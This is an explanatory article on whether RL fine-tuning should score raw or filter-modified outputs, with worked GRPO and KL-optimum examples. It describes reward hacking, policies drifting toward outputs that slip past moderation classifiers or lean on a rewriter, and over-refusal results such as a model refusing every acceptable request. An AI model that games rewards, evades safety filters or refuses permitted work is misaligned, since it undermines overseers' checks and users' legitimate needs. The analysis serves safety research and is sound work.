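# Output Moderation and the Reward Loop: Scoring Raw or Filtered Text When Fine-Tuning Language Models

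## Background: how a reward loop and an output filter meet

Reinforcement learning is a common late stage in training large language models. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a score, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Once the model is in service, a moderation classifier often checks each answer against a content policy so that the system can block or rewrite the ones it flags. Ball and Haupt (2026) observe in *Don't Walk the Line* that developers often fine-tune the model without taking the classifier into account.

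A developer can also run the classifier during training, and then has to choose which text to score. If the classifier flags a dangerous answer and the system replaces it with a polite refusal, the scoring procedure can grade either the original answer or the refusal. The grade influences what the model writes next time, so the two choices can teach quite different behaviour.

### One round of training

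*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the textbook account. The developer draws a prompt from a dataset, and the model being trained writes an answer. This model is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. One can therefore compute how likely it is to produce any piece of text in response to any prompt. A *reward model* then gives the answer a single number. The reward model is usually also a language model, which the developer has already trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the final result can assign the number instead.

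Then comes the update. In its simplest form it changes the policy's parameters, θ, in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes output *y* more likely after prompt *x*. The factor Ψ measures how good the outcome was. The update makes *y* more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The expression does not require the text scored to get Ψ to be the same as the text inside the logarithm. They are the same in ordinary training, but they can differ when the output is filtered.

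With enough optimization, the policy may drift far from the capable model it started as and produce text that scores well only because the reward model has flaws (*reward hacking*). The usual safeguard is a *KL penalty*, named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A frozen copy of the starting model computes its own probabilities for the text, and the training objective subtracts an amount that grows with the policy's distance from that copy. A weight, β, sets the penalty's strength, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. For a given β, an exact formula gives the policy that best balances reward against the penalty. Lambert reports that many adaptations of this code for reasoning tasks switch the penalty off entirely.

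A popular version of the loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a whole group of answers (64 per question in that work, with β at 0.04), and the reward model scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

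The result, the *advantage*, plays the part of Ψ. The KL penalty enters as a separate term, outside this comparison.

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The policy writes four answers, A to D, and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages are roughly +1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. With one score per answer, every token (word or word fragment) in an answer has the same advantage. The update pushes the probability of every token in A up and of every token in C and D down. B gets no push from the reward, even though 0.6 may be a good score. Because advantages are relative to the group, changing A's score also changes the advantages of the other three. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on finer-grained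 supervision for GRPO, also points this out. A filter can cause this by replacing every answer in a group with the same refusal.

### What an output filter does

An *output filter* is a moderation classifier together with a rule for what happens to flagged text. In Ball and Haupt's definition of the blocking version, the classifier assigns output *y* a score *t(y)*, and the filter passes *y* if the score is below a threshold τ and replaces it with a refusal otherwise. The *raw output* is the text as the policy wrote it. The *filtered output* is the raw output if it passed, and otherwise a refusal or a rewritten version.

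Whoever runs the filter picks the threshold. AWS's documentation page *Example configurations, results, and scores* describes severity scores from 0.0 to 1.0 for each category of harmful content, and the customer decides which score counts as a violation. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a moderation model that scores text from 0 to 100, with cutoffs of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A text that scores 50 is therefore a violation under the strict and moderate settings but acceptable under the loose one.

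What a filter blocks also changes over time. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the AI company Anthropic explains that it launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a very broad biology classifier, whose safety margin caught even requests that were almost certainly benign. The company later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier to let many more of those requests through. Such changes complicate training because a policy trained with one version of a filter may be deployed behind another.

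Systems also differ in what they do after a classifier flags text. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists blocking, which replaces the content with a preset message; masking, which replaces details such as a name or an email address with a tag; and a detect mode, which reports what the classifier found but leaves the text unchanged. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that uses a language model to replace a flagged response with a safe one. The same classifier then checks the replacement, and if it flags that too, the system blocks the turn without trying again.

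According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a less capable model may answer a blocked request instead. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, are simply blocked. A block can also come partway through an answer. Microsoft warns developers who use its content filter to plan for this, because they may receive incomplete text. In training, according to Lambert, answers that hit a length limit can differ from the kind of text a reward model was trained on and make its scores unpredictable. Answers cut off by a filter presumably have the same effect.

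Classifiers make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a harmless text that the filter flags, and a *missed violation* is an output that breaks the content policy but passes the filter. Rewriting does not remove the problem, because a second screening guarantees that the replacement passes the filter but not that it is safe, as Hu and colleagues point out. During training, a missed violation goes on to the reward model like any acceptable answer.

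Many systems also screen the user's prompt, sometimes before the model writes anything. Prompt screening changes which prompts the policy gets, but it does not raise the question of whether to score raw or filtered text, because there is no flagged output to score.

### One flagged answer, followed through the loop

Of the four answers about household cleaners, answer A scored highest because it was the most complete, but that included explaining how to produce the most gas. The classifier gives A a harm score of 0.8 and the other three 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The threshold is 0.5, so the filter flags only A.

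The filter can first affect training right after the policy writes A. If it acts there, the reward model receives a refusal or a rewrite instead of A. The filter can also act a step later, on the reward. In that case the trainer subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score when the classifier raises a flag, which requires only the detect mode. Next, GRPO averages the rewards in the group, and the trainer can remove A from the four before computing the average, which changes the advantages of B, C and D. Finally, the update makes the policy more or less likely to produce some text, and the trainer could supply either A or the rewrite as that text.

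An output filter also complicates the KL penalty, which is easy to overlook. In Lambert's description, the frozen model computes its probabilities on the same text that the policy wrote and the reward model scored. If a filter changes the text before the reward model scores it, there are two texts, and it is no longer clear which one the frozen model should use.

Two separate questions underlie these entry points. Which text does the reward model score, and which text does the update make more or less likely? Reporting only that "we trained with the filter on" doesn't fully answer either question, and the answers can make a large difference. Suppose the filter rewrites A into a sensible safety warning, and the reward model gives the warning 0.7. The group's scores are now 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, with an average of 0.55, so the flagged slot still has the highest score. If the update acts on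 the raw text, the policy becomes *more* likely to write the hazardous answer, because that answer is credited with the score of another model's rewrite. If the update acts on the rewrite, the policy becomes more likely to write the warning.

Using the rewritten text in the update also causes a problem, even though it sounds like the better option. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO assume that the text in the update came from the policy or a slightly older copy of it. They correct for the small mismatch between the two with a ratio, the probability of the text under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy that sampled it. No copy of the policy sampled the rewrite, so the ratio no longer corrects for how the text was produced.

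### The options and their names

The simplest option is *scoring the raw output* and running the filter only at deployment. Training can still address safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage that scores the model's own outputs, penalising unsafe ones according to their severity and rewarding helpfulness in those that comply with OpenAI's policies. With this option, the deployment filter affects neither the rewards nor the choice of training text, whereas every other option puts the filter *inside the loop*.

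In *scoring the filtered output*, the reward model scores the policy's text after it has passed through the filter, but the update still acts on the raw text. An *intervention penalty* is an amount that the trainer subtracts from the reward whenever the filter acts, even when the filtered text is good. *Dropping flagged samples* means leaving them out of the update, so they are neither reinforced nor discouraged. *Training on the rewritten text* means using the filter's replacement for both the score and the update.

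The last option is to use *the classifier's score as a reward term*. The trainer ignores what the filter would do to the text and feeds *t(y)*, or some function of it, directly into the reward. Unlike an intervention penalty, which is zero until the filter acts, this term can also distinguish between two answers that would both pass. Ball and Haupt call training a model to trigger the filter less often a standard approach, whether the filter's signal enters the reward directly or through preference data.

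The table shows each option applied to answer A, assuming reward model scores of 0.2 for a refusal and 0.7 for the rewrite, an intervention penalty of 0.5, and a weight of one for the classifier's score in the reward. The last column shows the reward minus the group average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Option | Text that earns the score | Text in the update | Push in this round |
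|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the raw output | A | A | +0.30 |
| Scoring the filtered output (blocking) | Refusal | A | −0.23 |
| Scoring the filtered output (rewriting) | Rewrite | A | +0.15 |
| Intervention penalty (blocking) | Refusal, minus 0.5 | A | −0.60 |
| Dropping flagged samples | None | None | None from A |
| Training on the rewritten text | Rewrite | Rewrite | +0.15, on the rewrite |
| Classifier's score as a reward term | A, minus its harm score | A | −0.20 |

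These numbers are invented for a single update, and the signs depend on them. If the reward model gave polite refusals 0.7, the −0.23 would become +0.15, and blocking would make A more likely. Dropping A also changes the average to 0.5 for the remaining three, so B, which had no push before, now gets a positive one. A developer can also combine the options by penalising the raw text and training on the rewrite in the same round.

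### The field that met the question first

Engineers training robots, vehicles and power systems faced these issues before people training language models did, in the field of safe reinforcement learning. There, the learner chooses an *action*, such as a steering command or a motor force, instead of producing text. A component that stops or replaces unsafe actions is called a *shield*, a term from a 2017 paper on shielding. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods by what they do to an unsafe action: replace it with a safe one, project it onto the nearest safe one, or mask the unsafe choices so that the learner cannot pick them. Blocking a language model's output is close to replacement, and rewriting it to keep as much of the answer as possible loosely resembles projection.

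Krasowski and colleagues also separate the two questions. Their "naive" scheme pairs the learner's own action with the reward for the executed action, which for a language model means scoring the filtered output. Their "adaption penalty" scheme lowers that reward when the learner picked an unsafe action. "Safe action" learning credits the executed action, like training on the rewritten text, and "both" uses the penalised action and the safe one together.

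The analogy is useful but inexact. A robot's executed action changes the situation it faces next, whereas in the standard language-model setup the episode ends with the answer. The safety check in a provably safe method may also reject a safe action, but it never passes an unsafe one as long as its model of the machine holds, a guarantee that moderation classifiers lack.

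## What the policy converges to under each choice: a worked example

The push on one answer in one round shows only training's initial direction. If the objective includes a KL penalty, we can also calculate where training ends, because an exact formula gives the best policy for any reward. Scoring filtered text instead of raw text is equivalent to changing the reward, so the same formula covers both.

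### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes output *y*, π_ref(y) the probability under the frozen starting model, and *r(y)* the reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the policy that achieves the maximum:

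$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each output's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing these products by *Z*, their sum over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

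$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the unique best policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves uniqueness from this property and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered a formula already known in physics and control theory. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief about which text to write, and the reward as evidence that updates it.

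For comparing training options, the most useful form is the ratio between two outputs *a* and *b*, in which *Z* cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to explain why reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs less varied. They calculate that with β at 0.001, which they call a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equal outputs 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They also point out that two outputs with equal rewards keep their starting ratio whatever β is.

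### Putting the filter into the formula

Let *f(y)* be the text the filter outputs when the policy writes *y*. When the reward model scores the filtered output, the reward for *y* is r(f(y)), and the average reward is the sum of π(y) r(f(y)) over all *y*. The proof above holds for any reward function, so the optimum has the same form with r(f(y)) in place of r(y). An intervention penalty *c* lowers the reward to r(f(y)) − c whenever the filter acts on *y*. The KL penalty applies to the raw text throughout.

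Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, prove a more general result. Whatever procedure a language model's outputs go through before use, such as drawing several samples and keeping the best, the optimal policy solves the ordinary KL-penalised problem with a transformed reward. Their objective is the chance of beating the starting model's output, not a raw score, and the transformed reward can depend on the policy itself, which makes it hard to compute. A filter that handles each output separately avoids this difficulty. In safe reinforcement learning, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, also give the learner the reward of the action that the filter lets through or substitutes, though their result assumes a perfect filter.

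### One prompt with four outputs

In this simplified version of the earlier example, a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the policy can write only four responses. V is a violation that the filter catches, and M contains the same forbidden content in wording that the filter misses. S is a safe and useful answer, and R is a refusal. The reward model scores completeness, not compliance with the content policy, so V and M both get the top score. The blocking filter replaces V with a refusal that scores 0.2, while the rewriting filter turns V into a text that scores 0.95.

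| Output | Starting probability | Score of raw text | Score after blocking | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, caught violation | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| M, missed violation | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| S, safe useful answer | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| R, refusal | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With β = 0.2, the raw scores divided by β are 5, 5, 4 and 1, and their exponentials are about 148.4, 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives weights of 72.7 for V, 1.48 for M, 16.4 for S and 0.54 for R. The weights add up to 91.1, so V's final probability is 72.7/91.1, or 79.8%.

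If the filter blocks V before scoring, the weight of V drops to 0.49 × 2.7, or 1.33. The other three weights stay the same, but the total falls to 19.7, so their shares each grow by a factor of 4.6. The remaining rows of the next table follow the same calculation, and one includes an intervention penalty of 0.5.

| Option | V | M | S | R | V and M together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 1.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
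| Scoring the raw output | 79.8% | 1.6% | 18.0% | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| Scoring the filtered output (blocking) | 6.7% | 7.5% | 83.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Blocking with an intervention penalty | 0.6% | 8.0% | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Scoring the filtered output (rewriting) | 75.5% | 2.0% | 21.8% | 0.7% | 77.4% |

The last column gives the violation rate if someone later removes the filter. With the filter in place, only M reaches users as a violation.

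### Caught violations and refusals

Blocking cuts V from 49% to 6.7% because S receives a higher reward than a refusal. V and R now receive exactly the same reward, so training doesn't favor refusals over violations. R falls by the same proportion as V, and their ratio stays at 49 to 20.

This matters most for prompts that have no safe useful answer, which the developer would presumably want the policy to learn to refuse. If we remove S from the example and rescale the other starting probabilities, training on blocked text converges to 39.6% V, 44.2% M and 16.2% R. If M is also impossible, the policy stays at 71% V and 29% R because every output earns 0.2. In GRPO, this is the case where all the scores in a group are tied and every advantage is zero.

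An intervention penalty breaks the tie. It multiplies the weight of V by exp(−c/β), which is about one twelfth for c = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The policy now writes V about a fifth as often as R, down from about two and a half times as often. The penalty's effect depends on its size relative to β. With β at 0.5, the same penalty would cut the weight of V by a factor of less than three.

### Missed violations

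M starts at 1% and ends at 1.6% under raw scoring but 7.5% under blocking. The filter never alters M, and M's weight is 1.48 in both cases. The results differ because, under raw scoring, V scores the same as M and starts out 49 times as likely, so it takes most of the probability that M would otherwise gain. Blocking removes this competition and leaves M as the highest-scoring output.

If the developer deploys both policies behind the blocking filter, however, the one trained on filtered text delivers more violations per prompt but not per non-refusal answer. Users of the policy trained on raw text get a refusal 80.4% of the time, mostly because the filter blocks V. They get S 18.0% of the time and M 1.6%. Users of the policy trained on filtered text get refusals 9.5% of the time, S 83.0% and M 7.5%. In both systems, M makes up 8.3% of the answers that aren't refusals, up from 3.2% before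 training. The share is the same because the ratio of M to S depends only on their starting probabilities and rewards, which the filter doesn't change. A developer who measures only one of these rates could misjudge the filter's effect.

The intervention penalty doesn't help here, since it applies only when the filter acts. M's share even rises slightly, to 8.0%, because the share V loses is divided among M and the other remaining outputs. An infinitely large penalty would remove V and leave M at 8.1%.

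Weakening the KL penalty makes the problem much worse. At β = 0.1, blocking leads to 19.7% M, and at β = 0.05 to 64.5%. As β approaches zero, M's share approaches 100%, because only M earns a reward of 1.0. GX-Chen and colleagues give the condition for two outputs to be equally likely at the optimum, and in this example M overtakes S once β falls below 0.2/log 30, or about 0.059. In their simulation with two high-reward outputs, which did not use a language model, the condition predicted that the policy would switch its preference at a β of about 0.132, and the switch came between 0.15 and 0.10. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising average reward pushes a policy towards a narrow set of outputs, and that the KL penalty only opposes this push.

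The example's β of 0.2 is well above the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath* and near the top of the range tested in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which compares six values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model. A developer could keep β high to hold M down, but how much this hurts performance varies by task. With β at 0.3, the small model solved 82.5% of one set of problems in at least one of eight attempts, slightly more than with a rival method that replays earlier solutions. On another set, it solved 20.7%, compared with 81.6% under the rival method.

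### A good rewriter makes violations pay

If the filter rewrites text instead of blocking it, V rises from 49% to 75.5%. V is scored on its rewrite, as answer A was earlier, so its reward is 0.95, compared with 0.8 for writing S directly.

A weaker rewriter would also cause this effect. If its text scored only 0.8, the same as S, V would still end at 59.2%, because V was more likely than S before training and would stay so while both gained on R. Whenever the rewrite scores above about 0.72, the policy ends up writing V more often than it did before training. Improving the rewriter therefore makes the policy's own text worse, while users see better answers.

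Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, explain this for reinforcement learning agents in general. They show that a learner that maximises total reward ends up with the best policy for the modified environment, which includes whatever replaces its actions. Some other learning algorithms ignore the modification. Langlois and Everitt warn that if a supervisor overrides an agent during training but not in deployment, the agent shouldn't learn to rely on the overrides. A policy that writes V three quarters of the time relies on them heavily. Without the rewriter, 77.4% of its outputs are violations, compared with 14.3% for the policy trained with blocking.

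A penalty helps, but it has to be large enough to offset the reward V gains from the rewrite. Subtracting 0.5 leaves V with a reward of 0.45 and a final share of 20.2%. To match the 6.7% that blocking achieves without a penalty, the developer would have to subtract 0.75, or more if the rewriter improved.

### When the reward model recognises violations

So far the reward model's scores have not depended on the content policy, which makes scoring the raw output look far worse than it needs to be. Published training methods do take the policy into account. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, for example, a written specification for each category of prompt determines which outputs the reward penalises as unsafe. Suppose the reward model now gives V and M a score of 0.1, less than a refusal gets. The outcomes at β = 0.2 change as follows.

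| Option | V | M | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the raw output | 4.6% | 0.1% | 92.3% | 3.1% |
| Scoring the filtered output (blocking) | 7.3% | 0.1% | 89.6% | 3.0% |
| Blocking with an intervention penalty | 0.6% | 0.1% | 96.1% | 3.2% |
| Scoring the filtered output (rewriting) | 77.0% | under 0.1% | 22.3% | 0.7% |

Scoring the raw output now works well, and putting a blocking filter in front of the reward model makes V more common. The reward model would have given V 0.1, but it receives a refusal instead and gives that 0.2. A rewriter increases V far more. Scoring the raw text would have nearly eliminated V, but the reward model scores the repaired text, and V ends at 77.0%. A filter inside the loop can therefore keep a competent reward model from penalizing bad outputs, even though it can also compensate for a poor one.

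The good result for M is less secure. It requires the reward model to recognise violations that the classifier misses, and the two may well fail on the same texts, especially if they were trained on similar data. Suppose the reward model gives V 0.1 but mistakenly gives M 1.0. Scoring the raw output then leads to 4.2% V and 7.7% M, which is about as much M as blocking produced with the reward model that ignored violations. The result for M therefore depends mostly on how the reward model scores the classifier's errors, and its accuracy on violations in general could hide a weakness there. Experiments are needed to measure how often policies find such errors.

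### Where real training departs from the example

The formula gives the optimum of the stated objective, and popular algorithms don't exactly pursue that objective. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where GRPO settles if one ignores its limit on the size of each update. For very large groups, the policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1 - \dfrac{r(y) - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\beta\,\mathrm{std}(r)}}$$

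where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards under the final policy. As the policy concentrates on fewer outputs, the standard deviation shrinks, and the KL penalty loses force just when it is needed. Putting the blocking example into this formula, still with β at 0.2, gives about 94% M and 3.5% S. The exponential formula gave 7.5% M. V and R still keep their ratio of 49 to 20, since they earn equal rewards. A value of β that seems cautious for one algorithm can thus be very weak for another.

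The outcome also depends on how the training code estimates the KL penalty from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) finds that GRPO's usual method gives biased gradients and so doesn't optimise the intended objective, though it trained stably in the paper's mathematics experiments with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A more serious problem arises if the code puts the plain log-probability ratio directly into the loss. The gradient of that term averages out to zero, so the policy trains as though there were no penalty, whatever the value of β. In the blocking example, the policy would then move towards M.

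Real training also stops long before it reaches the optimum, and M is rare at the start. With a 1% chance per answer, a group of 64 contains at least one M only about 47% of the time, and a group of four only about 4% of the time, so a short run may never reinforce it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Stopping early can therefore have some of the effect of a larger β, and it leaves the policy somewhere between the first row of the results table and the row for the chosen option. The formula doesn't show which outputs' probabilities will have changed most by then, because that depends on the order in which the policy samples and learns them.

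The example also treats the policy as a list of four probabilities that training can set to any values. A language model produces all its probabilities from shared parameters and may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. When β is small, even a slightly higher share of valid outputs outweighs closeness to the starting model, so the best policy the model can represent may produce a much narrower range of outputs than the ideal one.

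Shared parameters also connect prompts to each other. A policy that learns the wording of M on one prompt may use it on thousands of others where M's starting probability was far below 1%. Refusals can spread in the same way, and so can good answers. For instance, practice at writing S on easy prompts might displace V on hard ones. The example's formula can't predict which of these effects would dominate because it treats each prompt separately.

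Finally, the example treats V and M as single texts with a fixed line between them. Each actually stands for many texts, and some caught violations may need only small wording changes to get past the classifier. Ball and Haupt argue that errors in both directions are most common near the classifier's threshold, and that training a model to avoid the filter pushes its outputs there. If so, a policy can reach a missed violation more easily than M's 1% starting probability suggests, since it could get there from V in small steps.

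## Scoring the raw output: what published pipelines do and what it costs

In the worked example, scoring the raw output worked well when the reward model detected content policy violations and badly when it did not. Developers who publish their methods aim for the first case. They score the language model's raw output and try to build knowledge of the content policy into the reward.

### How five pipelines build safety into the reward

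Meta used two reward models for its chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), one for helpfulness (R_h) and one for safety (R_s). A rule chose between them for each output:

$$R(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} R_s(y \mid x) & \text{if prompt } x \text{ is tagged, or } R_s(y \mid x) < 0.15 \\ R_h(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. For those prompts, the reward used only the safety score. For the rest, it used the helpfulness score unless the safety score fell below 0.15. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below that cutoff were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could score 0.16 for safety and still receive its full helpfulness reward. The threshold inside the reward thus misses violations in the same way a filter would, even though the text itself is unfiltered.

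OpenAI tried something more detailed a year later. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour into small yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A grader language model reads the policy's output and estimates how likely each statement is to be true. These probabilities, and some combinations of them, are the features φ in the total reward:

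$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The first term is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. To set the weights *w*, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt and fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the answers correctly. For a prompt that the model should refuse, a good refusal had to score higher than a preachy one, and both had to score higher than an answer with the forbidden content. The method needs a capable grader, since the smallest model they tried judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest judged 94% correctly.

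The rule-based model achieved an F1 score of 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human safety rankings. F1 here combines the share of outputs free of disallowed content with the share of acceptable requests that the model doesn't refuse. The human-feedback model produced no disallowed content in the human evaluation, but it answered only 84.7% of the acceptable requests. The rule-based model scored about 97% on both measures. A model trained on helpfulness alone reached an F1 of 95.8, so most of the gap between the first two models comes from the human-feedback model's over-refusal. The evaluators were members of the research team, and they used only 353 prompts.

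An earlier result, from the first training run with the human data, was worse. The model got a perfect safety score but refused every acceptable request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the rankings, which contained too few examples of bad refusals. Scoring raw text gives the reward model the chance to tell violations from good answers, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so reliably.

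This pipeline uses a moderation classifier to help select the safety-related prompts and check the synthetic answers used to fit the weights. The classifier does not change the policy's outputs before the reward model scores them.

In *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai, Pan and colleagues treat safety as a constraint. They train a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a separate *cost model* on judgements of harm, both of which read the sampled response. The cost *C* is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. Ideally, no response would ever have a positive cost, which is also what an output filter tries to ensure. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, the method constrains the average instead:

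$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d$$

J_R is the average reward, and *d* is a constant that makes the constraint stricter or looser. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, the weight on harm. λ rises while the average cost is too high, which makes safety count for more, and falls once the constraint holds by some margin, so the developer doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty in advance, such as the intervention penalty of 0.5 in the worked example.

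A constraint on average cost can still allow harmful answers. Suppose three harmless answers have a cost of −3 each and one harmful answer has a cost of 6. The average is −0.75, which satisfies the constraint if *d* is zero, even though one answer in four is harmful. A policy that meets the constraint could therefore still need a filter.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

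$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here *s* measures how well the response complies with the content policy, and *h* measures how helpful it is. A response that severely violates the policy has an *s* of zero and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can receive a fair amount of reward, because a clear explanation and constructive alternatives also raise *h*.

This matters for prompts with no safe useful answer, where scoring blocked text gave violations and refusals the same reward. Under the worked example's formula with β = 0.2, a violation that earns 0 becomes about a fifth as common as a good refusal that earns 0.5. Scoring the raw text therefore achieves the same result as the intervention penalty.

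OpenAI tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%. In automated grading, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. The production comparison between GPT-5 and the older o3 shows larger gains, but those models differ in much more than safety training.

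Both of OpenAI's scores depend on the prompt and the *final response*, not the reasoning that precedes it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary, but the safety reward model scores the whole response, including the reasoning. For reasoning models, "the raw output" can therefore mean the final response alone or the response with its reasoning. On HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 scored 58% with its reasoning hidden and 35% with it shown, before any external filtering.

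DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. During policy training, each general prompt belongs to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and the matching reward model scores the response. The safety model therefore never scores an unsafe answer to a helpfulness prompt, and there is no fallback like Meta's 0.15 cutoff. DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 training steps because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

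The official DeepSeek service adds a separate risk-control system. It first compares the user's query with a list of keywords. If one matches, another DeepSeek model, V3, judges the query and the response against eleven written safety standards. The system can then retract the exchange.

| Pipeline | Text scored | What scores it for safety | Separate filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Policy's response | Safety reward model, chosen by a rule | Not part of the reward method |
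| Mu and colleagues | Policy's response | Grader model and weighted rules | Not part of the method |
| Dai and colleagues | Policy's response | Cost model | Not part of the method |
| *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* | Policy's final response | Graded safety score, multiplied by helpfulness | Not part of the method |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Whole response, including reasoning | Safety reward model | Yes, in the official service |

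None of the five pipelines scores filtered text, and no other published pipeline for a deployed language model appears to either. Even experiments that use a moderation classifier in training, such as Ball and Haupt's and those with Qwen3Guard, add its rating of the raw text to the reward. Companies don't publish every detail of their training, so some may score filtered text.

Documents from 2026 describe more elaborate systems around the policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers and offline misuse detection as separate layers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describes the two as configurations of a single model. Fable 5, the general-use version, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. These descriptions don't establish whether the training reward was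 based on raw or filtered text, but they show that one policy may have to work in two systems with different filters. A policy fitted closely to one system would fit the other poorly.

### The case for keeping the filter out of training

The most practical argument for scoring raw output is that the reward doesn't depend on the filter, so changing the filter doesn't make the training out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards and, in its own tests, cut the number of biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85%. A policy trained behind the earlier, much broader safeguards would have had little practice on the questions that the new ones let through.

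A filter can still depend on the policy. OpenAI reports adding activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal activity, to its safeguards for GPT-5.6. Such a classifier presumably has to match the model it monitors, so retraining the policy could mean retraining the filter too.

Raw scoring also helps keep the filter a separate check. If the filter does not affect the reward, training does not reward outputs for evading it. Blocking text before scoring, by contrast, made missed violations more common in the worked example, at least with a reward model that ignored the content policy.

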